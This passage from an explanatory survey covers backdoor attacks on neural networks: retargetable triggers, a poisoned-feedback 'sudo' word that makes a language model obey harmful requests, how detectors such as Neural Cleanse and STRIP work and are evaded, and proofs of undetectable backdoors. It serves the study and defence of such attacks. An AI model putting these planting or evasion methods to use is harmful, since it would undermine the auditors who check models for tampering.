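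With a third type of trigger, the rest of the input specifies the behaviour. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a secret word that, added to any prompt, makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Rando and Tramèr compare the word to "sudo", the command that gives a user administrator powers. They found this backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier ones in language models. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) develops a defence against triggers of this type.

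Such a trigger needs very little information, since it only signals the model to stop refusing. The request specifies what the attacker wants, and the model follows it using its ordinary ability to follow instructions. The attacker can ask for something that nobody had thought of when the backdoor was planted, but cannot get anything that the model is unable to produce.

This gives the attacker a free choice of target only if they write the prompt themselves and can change the request as they like. If they can only insert the trigger into another person's prompt, that person's words determine what the model does.

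### Evidence from image captions

In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor in models that write captions for images. This is the nearest equivalent to the programmable trojan in a model with open-ended output. The trigger stands for a picture, and the model describes that picture instead of the input image. The attacker needs to alter only some of the training examples and can choose a new caption after deployment.

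Lin and colleagues compared their attack with three earlier ones, TrojVLM, MTAttack and IAG, which they adapted to the task. The table shows success rates in per cent, mostly on the model LLaVA-1.6, for targets that did and did not appear in the altered training data.

| Attack | Targets in the training data | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM, with several targets | 97.6 | 0 |
| MTAttack | 100 | 0 |
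| IAG, two versions | 69.4 and 98.0 | 37.3 and 49.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, visible picture as trigger | 97.3 | 92.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, faint noise as trigger | 90.6 | 86.0 |

The zeros are unsurprising because TrojVLM and MTAttack teach the model separate pairs of trigger and caption, which give it no way to interpret a trigger it has never seen. The picture-based attack, like the universal backdoor of Schneider and colleagues, instead teaches the model a general way to work out the target from the trigger.

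With *Imperio* (2024), the attacker states the target in plain language, and a generator turns the instruction into a trigger for an image classifier. Lin and colleagues point out that the output must still be one of the classifier's existing classes. A flexible way of naming the target therefore does not by itself let the attacker choose targets that were unknown when the backdoor was planted.

Their attacker can also start from text. They took 200 captions from a public collection, used an image generator to make a picture for each, and turned the pictures into abstract patches. The attack succeeded on 89.15% of 4,000 patched images.

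As with classifiers, the attack's success rate is limited by how well the model recognizes the trigger picture. When LLaVA-1.6 received only the trigger picture, its caption matched the target 90% of the time, so the 92% in the table is about as high as the rate could go. In 2019, an attack on VGG16 reached only about 69% of that model's limit.

Comparison with a clean model matters as much here as it did for classifiers. The visible picture succeeded 43.33% of the time on a model with no backdoor, since a captioning model may well mention a picture pasted into the corner of an image. The backdoor therefore added about 49 percentage points. The faint noise succeeded 1.67% of the time on the clean model, so the backdoor added about 84 points, even though the noise had a lower success rate on the backdoored model.

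The success rates are harder to compare with those of classifiers, which either output the target class or do not. Lin and colleagues count a caption as a success if a program that compares the meanings of sentences gives it a similarity score of at least 0.6, so a caption can pass with some details wrong. They also tested only captioning, where the attacker controls an image, so their figures are a poor guide to how easily someone could plant a similar backdoor in a model that reads only text.

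Thinking of a retargetable backdoor as a set of fixed-target backdoors, one per class, is also less useful here. An auditor can test a ten-class model for all ten targets but cannot list every possible caption. Lin and colleagues conclude that searching target by target is computationally impossible. All of these triggers make the caption stop depending on most of the image, so an auditor might still look for that effect.

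## Whether a free choice of target makes a backdoor harder to detect

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so an auditor can go through them one at a time and measure how small a change to an image will force the model to output each one. Many detectors do this and look for a class that stands out. The argument that a retargetable backdoor escapes them has five steps:

1. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. The trigger moves any input into that class, so the smallest change that does this is no larger than the trigger.
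2. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the target class is much easier to reach than the others.
3. Detectors look for a class that is much easier to reach than the others.
4. A retargetable backdoor creates a shortcut to every class.
5. No class is then much easier to reach than the others, so the detectors find nothing.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues set out the first three steps and built a widely used detector on them. They assumed that most classes in a backdoored model would have no shortcut, because planting many backdoors in one model would put an attacker at greater risk of discovery. But they also pointed out that extra backdoors make each trigger less of an outlier and so harder to detect, which is step 5.

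The argument holds for a detector that only compares one model's classes with each other, but it fails if the auditor can tell in some other way that a shortcut is suspiciously short.

### How Neural Cleanse raises an alarm

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled images. It uses trigger inversion, which means searching for the smallest change that forces a given class:

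1. For a class t, the program looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The altered image is (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.
2. The program adjusts m and Δ to minimise L(f(altered image), t) + λ · |m|, where L is the loss function and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term rewards changes that push images into class t, and the second rewards small masks. The program tunes λ as it goes, so that the final trigger works on more than 99% of the images.
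3. It repeats the search for every class, which gives one trigger size |m| per class.
4. It takes the median of these sizes and each class's distance from that median. The median of the distances is the median absolute deviation.
5. It divides each class's distance by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The result is the class's anomaly index. The constant makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.
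6. It raises an alarm if a class has an unusually small trigger and an anomaly index above 2.

The table works through two invented models with ten classes each. One has a fixed-target backdoor and the other a retargetable one.

| | One target class | Every class a target |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sizes | 8, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 66 | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| Median | 59.5 | 8 |
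| Median absolute deviation | 2.5 | 1 |
| Deviation × 1.4826 | 3.71 | 1.48 |
| Distance of the smallest size from the median | 51.5 | 1 |
| Anomaly index of the smallest | 13.9 | 0.7 |
| Alarm | Yes | No |

Every class in the retargetable model is about as easy to reach as the single target class in the other model. The index does not detect this because it measures each class's distance from the model's own median, which the backdoor has also shifted.

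In Wang and colleagues' main tests, six models with fixed-target backdoors all had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. The search usually recovered something close to the planted trigger. In a traffic-sign model with a planted white square of 16 pixels, it found a trigger of size 14.7 in the same place. But in a face-recognition model with a planted square of 576 pixels, it found a working trigger of size 171, so a much smaller trigger than the attacker intended can activate a backdoor.

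The detector can also flag classes that are not backdoor targets. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes and one planted target, it flagged 23 others. Wang and colleagues consider this a useful warning, because it was easier to make the model misclassify inputs as those classes than as the rest.

### Adding targets one at a time

The same paper contains the best test of step 5. Wang and colleagues increased the number of target classes but kept the type of trigger the same, giving each class its own small patch with a distinctive colour pattern. The table shows how many targets a model could have before the alarm became unreliable.

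| Model | Classes | Most targets detected | Share of classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30.0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2 |

So the argument holds for this alarm. An attacker can silence it by adding targets, even if they only want to use one.

The alarm failed with fewer target classes than a calculation with medians would predict. If 7, 8 and 9 replace 55, 57 and 58 in the first invented list, four of the ten classes are targets, and the smallest trigger still has an index of about 7. The index drops to 0.7 only when a fifth class becomes a target. Trigger sizes probably vary more between classes in real models, so the index starts lower and doesn't have to fall as far before the alarm fails.

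The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target class, and in the traffic-sign model every target class had a smaller trigger than any class that was not a target. Wang and colleagues also planted a patch for each of the 43 traffic signs, which makes the backdoor fully retargetable, although they did not use that term. Even then, the recovered triggers were accurate enough to help them repair the model.

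Only the comparison between classes had failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious auditor could inspect the inverted triggers directly. A small coloured square that makes the model classify any picture as a stop sign is suspicious, even if the other 42 classes have similar triggers.

Evading the alarm can also make the attack less successful. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the attacker would need more than 375 targets to evade it, but the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once about 200 classes had triggers. The three smaller models could hold a trigger for every class without losing accuracy.

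### Comparing the model with clean ones

In the invented example, an auditor could check a trusted earlier version of the model, or train a few clean models, and find that clean models for the same task need triggers of about 60 pixels. The retargetable backdoor would then be easy to spot, because triggers of only 8 pixels would work for all ten classes.

The clean models have to be similar to the suspect one, because a trigger size that is suspicious in one model may be normal in another. When Wang and colleagues planted larger and larger single-target patches, Neural Cleanse could detect patches covering up to 18% of a digit image but up to 39% of a face image. They explain that an image has to be changed more to move it into another class when a model has many classes, as the face model does, so a large trigger is still small by comparison.

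With a suitable reference, extra targets make a backdoor easier for an auditor to find. To find a single target among 1,283 classes, the auditor would have to search about half of them on average, which would take about 2.6 hours at the 14.6 seconds per class that Wang and colleagues measured. If every class is a target, the auditor only has to search one.

Extra targets also give the search more chances to succeed. If it has a 30% chance of finding the trigger for any one target class, and the chances are independent, it would find at least one trigger across ten targets 97% of the time. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a search that cannot represent the attacker's type of trigger will fail on every class.

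An attacker could respond by using triggers as large as those that work on clean models, but would then lose their advantage over outsiders. A better response is to use a trigger that people can barely see but that is large by the auditor's measure, such as a faint pattern over the whole image. This works just as well for an attacker with one target.

### Marksman against three detectors

Marksman's triggers are faint in this way, which makes its test results harder to interpret. Doan and colleagues tested their backdoored classifiers with Neural Cleanse, STRIP and spectral signatures on all four of their datasets, and none of the three detectors found the attack. Not all of these detectors depend on a backdoor having a single target, although Doan and colleagues stress that all three were designed for that case.

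Neural Cleanse's anomaly index for Marksman stayed below 2 on every dataset, as expected if a free choice of target makes a backdoor harder to detect. However, Doan and colleagues did not test a version of Marksman with one target, so the low index might be due to the faint trigger instead.

Other experiments show that Neural Cleanse can miss a single-target backdoor because of its trigger. Wang and colleagues used a white square as the trigger on images of traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse stopped detecting the backdoor when the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Popovic and colleagues compiled detection rates for single-target backdoors with several types of trigger, mostly from an earlier study. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean models.

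| Dataset | Patch | Blended pattern | Colour filter | Patch that works on one source class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 70 | 13 | 7 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 100 | 51 | 21 |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | 75 | 68 | 23 | 0 |
| MNIST | 83 | 90 | 32 | 23 |

Replacing a patch trigger with a colour filter reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 13% without adding any targets. An attacker could not hope for a larger reduction from retargeting.

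Neural Cleanse might have detected a single-target Marksman. Marksman's trigger is a pattern added to the image, so it is more like the blended patterns, most of which Neural Cleanse detected. A rough calculation supports this. A mask value of 0.1 is enough to shift a mid-grey pixel by 0.05, Marksman's limit. Using that value for all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives a mask of size 102, about half the size of the 14-by-14 square that Neural Cleanse could still detect on traffic signs.

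However, Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image, whereas Marksman's patterns may differ from image to image. So either the free choice of target or the type of trigger could explain the result on its own. Training Marksman's generator for a single target class and repeating the test would show which one does.

**STRIP** screens the inputs to a model already in use. It overlays each incoming image with various clean images and records how the model classifies the mixtures. The model's classification of a cat picture changes when the picture is mixed with a ship, a dog or a truck, but a picture with a strong trigger keeps being classified as the target class. STRIP measures the spread of the classifications by their entropy and treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger. The entropy is zero if the classifications are all the same and about 2.3 bits if they are divided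 equally among five classes.

STRIP can detect backdoors that have more than one target. A Marksman image aimed at "truck" carries only the trigger for trucks, so if that trigger still worked after STRIP blended the image with others, the predictions would all be "truck". Doan and colleagues found similar entropies for clean and triggered images, which suggests that the trigger stopped working. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 5%, so blending in another picture easily obscures it. Marksman's success against STRIP is therefore better evidence that faint triggers make a backdoor harder to detect than that a free choice of target does.

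The universal backdoor allows a cleaner comparison because Schneider and colleagues tested STRIP on two kinds of trigger that each covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. STRIP rated a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one 88% of the time for the black-and-white grid and 69% of the time for the faint tint over the whole image. Guessing would give 50%. If the owner accepts false alarms on 10% of clean images, STRIP misses 39% of images with the grid and 68% of those with the tint. Both triggers had the same number of targets, so the difference comes from the type of trigger.

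The **spectral signatures** method finds the direction in which a model's internal features vary most across a set of examples, then scores each example by how strongly its features line up with that direction. Poisoned examples get extreme scores if the trigger adds the same strong feature to all of them. Following the original test of the method, Doan and colleagues mixed 500 triggered images with 5,000 clean ones, and the two groups' scores overlapped.

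A free choice of target could help the attacker here by spreading the poisoned examples more thinly. If an attacker poisons 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labels them all as trucks, more than half of the images labelled "truck" are poisoned. If the attacker divides the poisoned images equally among the ten classes, 10% of each class is poisoned. But the share in Doan and colleagues' test was also close to 10%, and the method's designers had used the same proportions, so dilution alone probably does not explain the failure.

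Spectral signatures would be of little use against Marksman's attacker in any case, because the method is meant to check training data, and this attacker trains the model and delivers only the finished weights.

The number of targets clearly matters for SPECTRE, a related method that Schneider and colleagues describe. SPECTRE removes suspicious training examples from only one class, so with 1,000 target classes it could remove at most 0.1% of the poisoned images. An owner could presumably run a similar check on every class, but this would discard more clean images.

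Doan and colleagues write that these experiments "do not reasonably or effectively evaluate the performance of our approach", since no existing defence was designed for this kind of attack. The tests show that Marksman can get past three standard detectors, but they cannot show how much its free choice of target helped it do so.

### Matching histograms in the programmable trojan

Ji and colleagues claim that the programmable trojan is hard to detect, but they did not try trigger inversion. Their evidence is a set of histograms for the VGG16 model. The trojan's possible targets include classes that did not exist when the attacker planted it, which might seem to make it even harder to detect.

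Histograms of the weights in each layer look almost identical for the clean and backdoored models. Histograms of the neurons' outputs on triggered images do not match perfectly, but their means and variances are almost the same. Ji and colleagues add that two clean models trained separately would also differ from each other.

Matching histograms are weak evidence because a histogram doesn't show where each weight is. Suppose a neuron multiplies one pixel by 2 and another by −1 and adds the results. Swapping the two weights changes what the neuron computes but not the histogram. An attacker could shuffle all the weights in a layer, and ruin the model, without changing that layer's histogram.

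The comparison also requires the original model. An auditor who has it could subtract its weights from the suspect model's and see every change. This would not prove the changes were malicious, since legitimate retraining also changes weights, but it would reveal far more than a histogram.

Trigger inversion would be a more informative test, because the trojan's trigger is a compact visible patch, the kind Neural Cleanse handles best. However, the attack's low success rate might make it harder to detect. Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that work on more than 99% of images, but the planted patches succeeded at most 50% of the time on average, so the smallest trigger that meets the 99% requirement could be much larger than the attacker's patch. Patches made from especially recognisable pictures might succeed more often, in which case the search could find something similar.

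### Judging each class on its own

DeBackdoor, the detector by Popovic and colleagues, searches for a trigger for each class and reports a backdoor if any trigger has a high enough attack success rate, normally above 95%. It does not compare classes with each other. It only needs to query the model, so it can also be used for black-box audits.

The auditor first chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warping of the image, and a limit on its size. The auditor then searches for a trigger of that type using simulated annealing, which starts from a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step. The search keeps every change that improves the trigger. It also keeps some changes that make the trigger worse, many early on and fewer as the search continues, which helps it escape dead ends.

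The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not yet change any image's predicted class. For each image, Popovic and colleagues therefore subtract the model's highest probability for any other class from its probability for the target class. They convert this margin into a score that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and average the scores over the images. The search can then detect improvements in a trigger before any predicted class changes.

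With 32 images and 10,000 steps, a search took about a minute or less per class on one graphics processor. That is at least 320,000 queries per class, which the operator of an online service might notice or refuse. A retargetable backdoor would require less searching, because a successful search for any one class would be enough to detect it.

Popovic and colleagues also tested two types of trigger, WaNet and LIRA, with different numbers of targets. WaNet warps the image slightly. LIRA, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind Marksman, trains a generator to produce faint noise for each image. It is the fixed-target attack most similar to Marksman in these tests. The table shows the average smoothed success rate, in per cent, of the best triggers that DeBackdoor found.

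| Type of trigger searched for | Model | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | Clean | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Warping | WaNet, all-to-one | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Warping | WaNet, all-to-all | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Faint noise | Clean | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| Faint noise | LIRA, all-to-one | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Faint noise | LIRA, all-to-all | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

Using every class as a target made little difference to the scores DeBackdoor gave WaNet models. For LIRA, it lowered the score on traffic signs from 93.4% to 59.3%, but clean models scored only 10.2%. In all of these tests, every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one.

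All-to-all backdoors, which are not retargetable, are harder to find by searching for a trigger for each target class, because no single trigger sends all images to the same class. Popovic and colleagues had to run the search on images from one true class at a time. With a retargetable backdoor, the trigger for "truck" works on images of every class, so the ordinary search over mixed images should be enough.

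The results for LIRA also give some reason to think DeBackdoor could detect Marksman. LIRA's noise differs from image to image, but DeBackdoor found fixed noise patterns that worked on many images. Popovic and colleagues think training a model to respond to varying triggers also makes it respond to simpler, fixed ones. The same could happen with Marksman, which they did not test.

The auditor would still need to know where to set the threshold. Four of the six average scores for LIRA are below the usual threshold of 95%. Popovic and colleagues recommend a lower threshold when the search can only approximate the attacker's trigger, but an auditor with a single suspect model and no clean models for comparison would have to guess how much to lower it.

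Setting the limit on trigger size has similar risks. When the search could use patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28-by-28 images of digits, it found successful triggers even in clean models, because a patch that large can overwrite the digit. The wrong answers were concentrated on the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits. An auditor who stops comparing classes within the model loses a check that can help avoid this kind of false alarm.

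DeBackdoor may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a suitable template, so Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software. This limitation applies to backdoors with any number of targets.

### Do more targets leave more traces?

Popovic and colleagues tested eight attacks, including c-BaN, which was designed to target any class. DeBackdoor detected c-BaN whether the model had two triggers or ten. Two older black-box detectors, AEVA and B3D, generally did better as the number of triggers increased. Popovic and colleagues explain that many triggers for several target classes leave a "large footprint", and a detector needs to find only one of them.

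This would be direct evidence against the argument, but the paper's appendix describes the same c-BaN models as all-to-one. If the appendix is correct, each model had several triggers for a single target, and the result shows that extra triggers make a backdoor easier to find. It doesn't show what happens when those triggers have different targets.

AEVA and B3D are also unlikely to benefit from a shortcut to every class because, like Neural Cleanse, they look for one class with an unusually small trigger. Popovic and colleagues give this as a reason for the two methods' poor results on all-to-all attacks.

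### Checking inputs instead of the model

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines each input while the model is in use. The detector needs access to the model's layers and a set of clean images, 200 per class in the main tests. It checks whether the input resembles clean images of the predicted class at every layer.

Suppose a trigger makes the model label a cat as a truck. In the early layers, the image's features are close to those of other cats, and they move towards those of trucks only in later layers. At each layer, TED-LaST ranks the clean images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest truck. A real truck usually has another truck near the top of the list at every layer, unlike the altered cat. The detector compares the input's sequence of ranks with those of clean trucks, giving more weight to layers that separate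 the classes well. It sets its threshold so that about 5% of clean images cause a false alarm.

Because this check uses only the predicted class, the number of other classes the attacker could have chosen should not matter. Mo and colleagues tested it with up to two targets. They compared it with its predecessor, TED, and with STRIP, SCAn and TeCo. SCAn looks for classes whose features form two separate groups, and TeCo checks how consistently the model responds to different kinds of image corruption.

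The table shows their F1 scores, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a square trigger. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images that the detector catches.

| Detector | One target | Two targets, depending on the true class | Two targets, depending also on trigger strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 97.3 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| SCAn | 86.5 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
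| TeCo | 29.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| TED | 93.1 | 93.9 | 90.7 |
| TED-LaST | 98.0 | 95.5 | 92.8 |

STRIP's drop from 97.3% to 8.7% is not strong support for the argument, even though the shape of the trigger stayed the same. The backdoor also became dependent on the image's true class. STRIP overlays a second picture, which obscures that class, so the model may no longer respond to the trigger. A retargetable backdoor works on images of every class and has no such dependence, so the result does not carry over to it.

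The tests with two trigger strengths come closer to a free choice, since the attacker can select one of two targets by making the square fainter or stronger. STRIP mixes the image with another picture, which also weakens the trigger. This could make the model confuse the two targets, raising the entropy that STRIP measures and making the backdoor harder to detect. Other retargetable backdoors might share this advantage if they encode the target in the trigger's strength, but might not if they use its shape or position.

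The effect was not consistent either. In another version of the attack, Mo and colleagues added triggered images with correct labels to the training data, which teaches the model not to react to the trigger too readily. Against this version, STRIP scored 7.9% with one target and 94.6% with two. On traffic signs, going from one target to two reduced its score from 21.8% to 1.9%. The number of targets is therefore a poor predictor of whether STRIP will work.

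TED-LaST performed much better. Its F1 score was at least 85% in all the CIFAR-10 tests and at least 96% on traffic signs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it ranged from 87% to 98%. These results are encouraging for checking each input against its predicted class, but none of the attacks tested could reach every class, and none used a generator like Marksman's.

Even if such a detector works on retargetable backdoors, a buyer cannot use it to decide whether to install a model, because it only works once a triggered input arrives. False alarms would also be a much bigger problem in use than in the tests, which had equal numbers of clean and triggered images. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger and 5% of clean inputs set off the alarm, there will be about 500 false alarms for every triggered input. That may be acceptable at an office door, where the system can take a second photograph,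 but not in a car that has to react to a road sign.

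## What has been proved about hiding a backdoor

The tests in the previous section cover only existing detectors, and a better detector could overturn their results. A proof can cover every possible detector, but only for the kind of model it describes, and it usually assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues published the first such proofs for backdoors in 2022, and one of their constructions comes close to a retargetable backdoor that no amount of querying can expose.

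### Undetectability as a game

The definition uses a game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether to give the auditor an honest model or a backdoored one, and the auditor has to guess which it is. The auditor knows how the attack works but not the attacker's random choices, such as the backdoor key.

If the auditor guesses correctly with probability p, their advantage is |2p − 1|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an auditor who is always right. It also equals the gap between the shares of backdoored and honestly trained models that the auditor flags. For example, an auditor who flags 60% of backdoored models and 48% of honestly trained ones is right 56% of the time and has an advantage of 0.12.

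A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. An auditor is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power. The definition therefore describes a trend as models grow and doesn't give a figure for an auditor's advantage on a particular model.

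A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it even with access to every weight. The white-box guarantee is stronger because anyone who has the weights can also run the model and query it.

An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce clean accuracy, because an auditor could find it by measuring accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing the backdoored model with an honest model produced by one specified training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable under one choice of procedure could be obvious under another.

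### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition for two-class models, the key-holder can only flip the answer. They also define a backdoor for models that output a number between −1 and 1. There, the key-holder names one of the two extremes, and the trigger has to bring the output close to it. The key-holder can therefore choose the target, but only from those two values.

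They first describe a simpler construction. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which sets whether its count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The backdoor opens if every group meets its condition. An ordinary input passes all n checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. The sign of one more number then sets the output. This construction is not secure because anyone who reads the weights can find the secret bits, and anyone who knows the groups can work them out from a single triggered input.

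A digital signature fixes the second weakness. The owner signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing model h and treats each input x as three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and n bits σ that may or may not be a signature. The new model works as follows:

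- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output (−1)^y, which is 1 for y = 0 and −1 for y = 1.
- Otherwise, output h(x).

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the output they want, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the last part of the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits. A 512-bit signature, the length used in the common Ed25519 scheme, would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changing each by at most one brightness level out of 255. Such a trigger is fragile, since saving the image in a compressed format would probably scramble those bits. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes to make the trigger sturdier.

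The signed message therefore specifies the output, but with only one bit. Extending this to more classes looks straightforward, although Goldwasser and colleagues don't write it out. The attacker would give y enough bits to number the classes, which is ten bits for 1,000 classes, and the model would output class y whenever the signature is valid. The proof of secrecy doesn't seem to depend on y having only one bit. If it doesn't, a backdoor can be both fully retargetable and black-box undetectable. Someone who intercepts a triggered image could not redirect it to another class, because changing y would invalidate the signature.

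### Why queries cannot expose it

The backdoored model and the original give the same answer on every input without a valid signature. To find an input on which they differ, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which the scheme makes infeasible. A step-by-step search like DeBackdoor's does not help, because it relies on the model's scores improving as a trial trigger gets closer to a working one, and here a partly correct signature has no effect on the scores.

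As described in the previous section, a free choice of target gives a trigger search more chances to succeed. These extra chances make almost no difference when the backdoor uses signatures. If an auditor has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of forging a signature for one target class, their chance of forging one for at least one of 1,000 classes is at most about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Their definition compares an outsider who has only the model with one who can also ask the attacker for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second outsider is no better than the first at producing a new working trigger. This matters to an attacker who sells individual triggers, as in their example of a dishonest supplier who charges loan applicants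 for small changes to their applications that guarantee approval by a bank's model.

An auditor who reads the weights, however, may notice the signature checker, much as a customer would have spotted the extra network in the example by Gu and colleagues. The auditor could then copy the verification key and recognise every triggered input, but still could not produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep and may look fairly natural there, but they do not prove that an auditor would overlook such a checker.

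Choudhary and colleagues summarise two later developments of the signature idea. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) extended it to image classification. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) hid backdoors from auditors who can read the weights, in a broad range of neural networks and in language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs are the same size and do the same thing, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. This method is still far too slow for practical use.

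### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

The white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers a much simpler model, which has one hidden layer of random weights that nobody trains. Hidden neuron i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a random list of weights, bᵢ is a random number, and gᵢ · x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ, and the model's answer is the sign of the sum of all the wᵢφᵢ(x).

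The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. They choose a secret list s and draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. A sum of 0.8 becomes about −0.8, so the answer flips.

The tampered lists gᵢ lie close to a stack of evenly spaced parallel sheets, an arrangement called "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who knew the direction of the stack could see the sheets immediately, but without it the lists look like ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing tampered lists from random ones would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on the difficulty of these problems. The proof holds even if the auditor has the full model and its training data.

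This backdoor gives the attacker no choice of target. With two classes there is nothing to choose, and adding more classes would not obviously change that. If the output layer computed ten scores from the same neurons, adding s would turn each score into its negative, so the class that had scored lowest would become the answer. The image would then determine the target, as in an all-to-all backdoor. (This is an inference, since the proof covers only two classes.)

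The backdoor is also easy to copy. Every trigger is the same list s, so one input and its triggered version are enough to reveal s. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They regard this construction as a proof of concept, because developers normally train all the layers of a network and the proof does not cover weights that change after the attacker draws them.

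### Hiding a fixed target in a pretrained classifier

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues brought white-box proofs closer to the models that people actually download. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from a finished image classifier, leaves the encoder alone and changes only the final layers:

1. The attacker picks a few of the encoder's output features at random and computes a faint trigger that shifts mainly those features. No pixel value changes by more than 24 levels out of 255.
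2. In each layer before the last, the attacker picks some neurons at random. To the incoming weights of each one, they add a random multiple of the pattern formed by the chosen features. The neurons with the largest positive multiples respond most to the trigger, and they form the pattern for the next layer.
3. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest multiple to the target class, so that its score rises most.
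4. The attacker also adds random noise to all the incoming weights of every altered neuron.

The noise hides the pattern, and finding it is a case of Sparse PCA, a known problem in statistics. The problem is to tell whether a set of random points, each with d coordinates, spreads equally in every direction or slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only k of the coordinates. In the attack, each point is the change to one altered neuron's incoming weights.

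Choudhary and colleagues set k to about the square root of d. For a layer with 512 inputs, k is 22, and there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 of the 512 coordinates. A problem with that many possibilities can still be easy, so the proof has to assume that Sparse PCA is hard. Researchers base that belief on a much-studied conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

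The proof shows how to use any successful detector to solve Sparse PCA. To test whether a cloud of points is ordinary or altered, one adds the points to the weights of a clean model and runs the detector on the result. An ordinary cloud produces a clean model with noise and an altered cloud produces a backdoored model, so a detector that can tell these models apart also classifies the cloud.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The detector's advantage must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't establish how fast. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the advantage can't be negligible in the cryptographic sense, because there are known algorithms for Sparse PCA, though they are slow.

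The attacker chooses the target class in step 3 and cannot change it without editing the weights again. A backdoor can therefore be provably hard to find even with a fixed target. The proof covers only one hidden direction per layer, so it does not show that an attacker could hide a separate direction for every class.

### Measured accuracy and detection

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They used a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. "Noise only" is the reference model in the proof, which has the noise but no hidden pattern.

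| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, noise only | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
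| SVHN | Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
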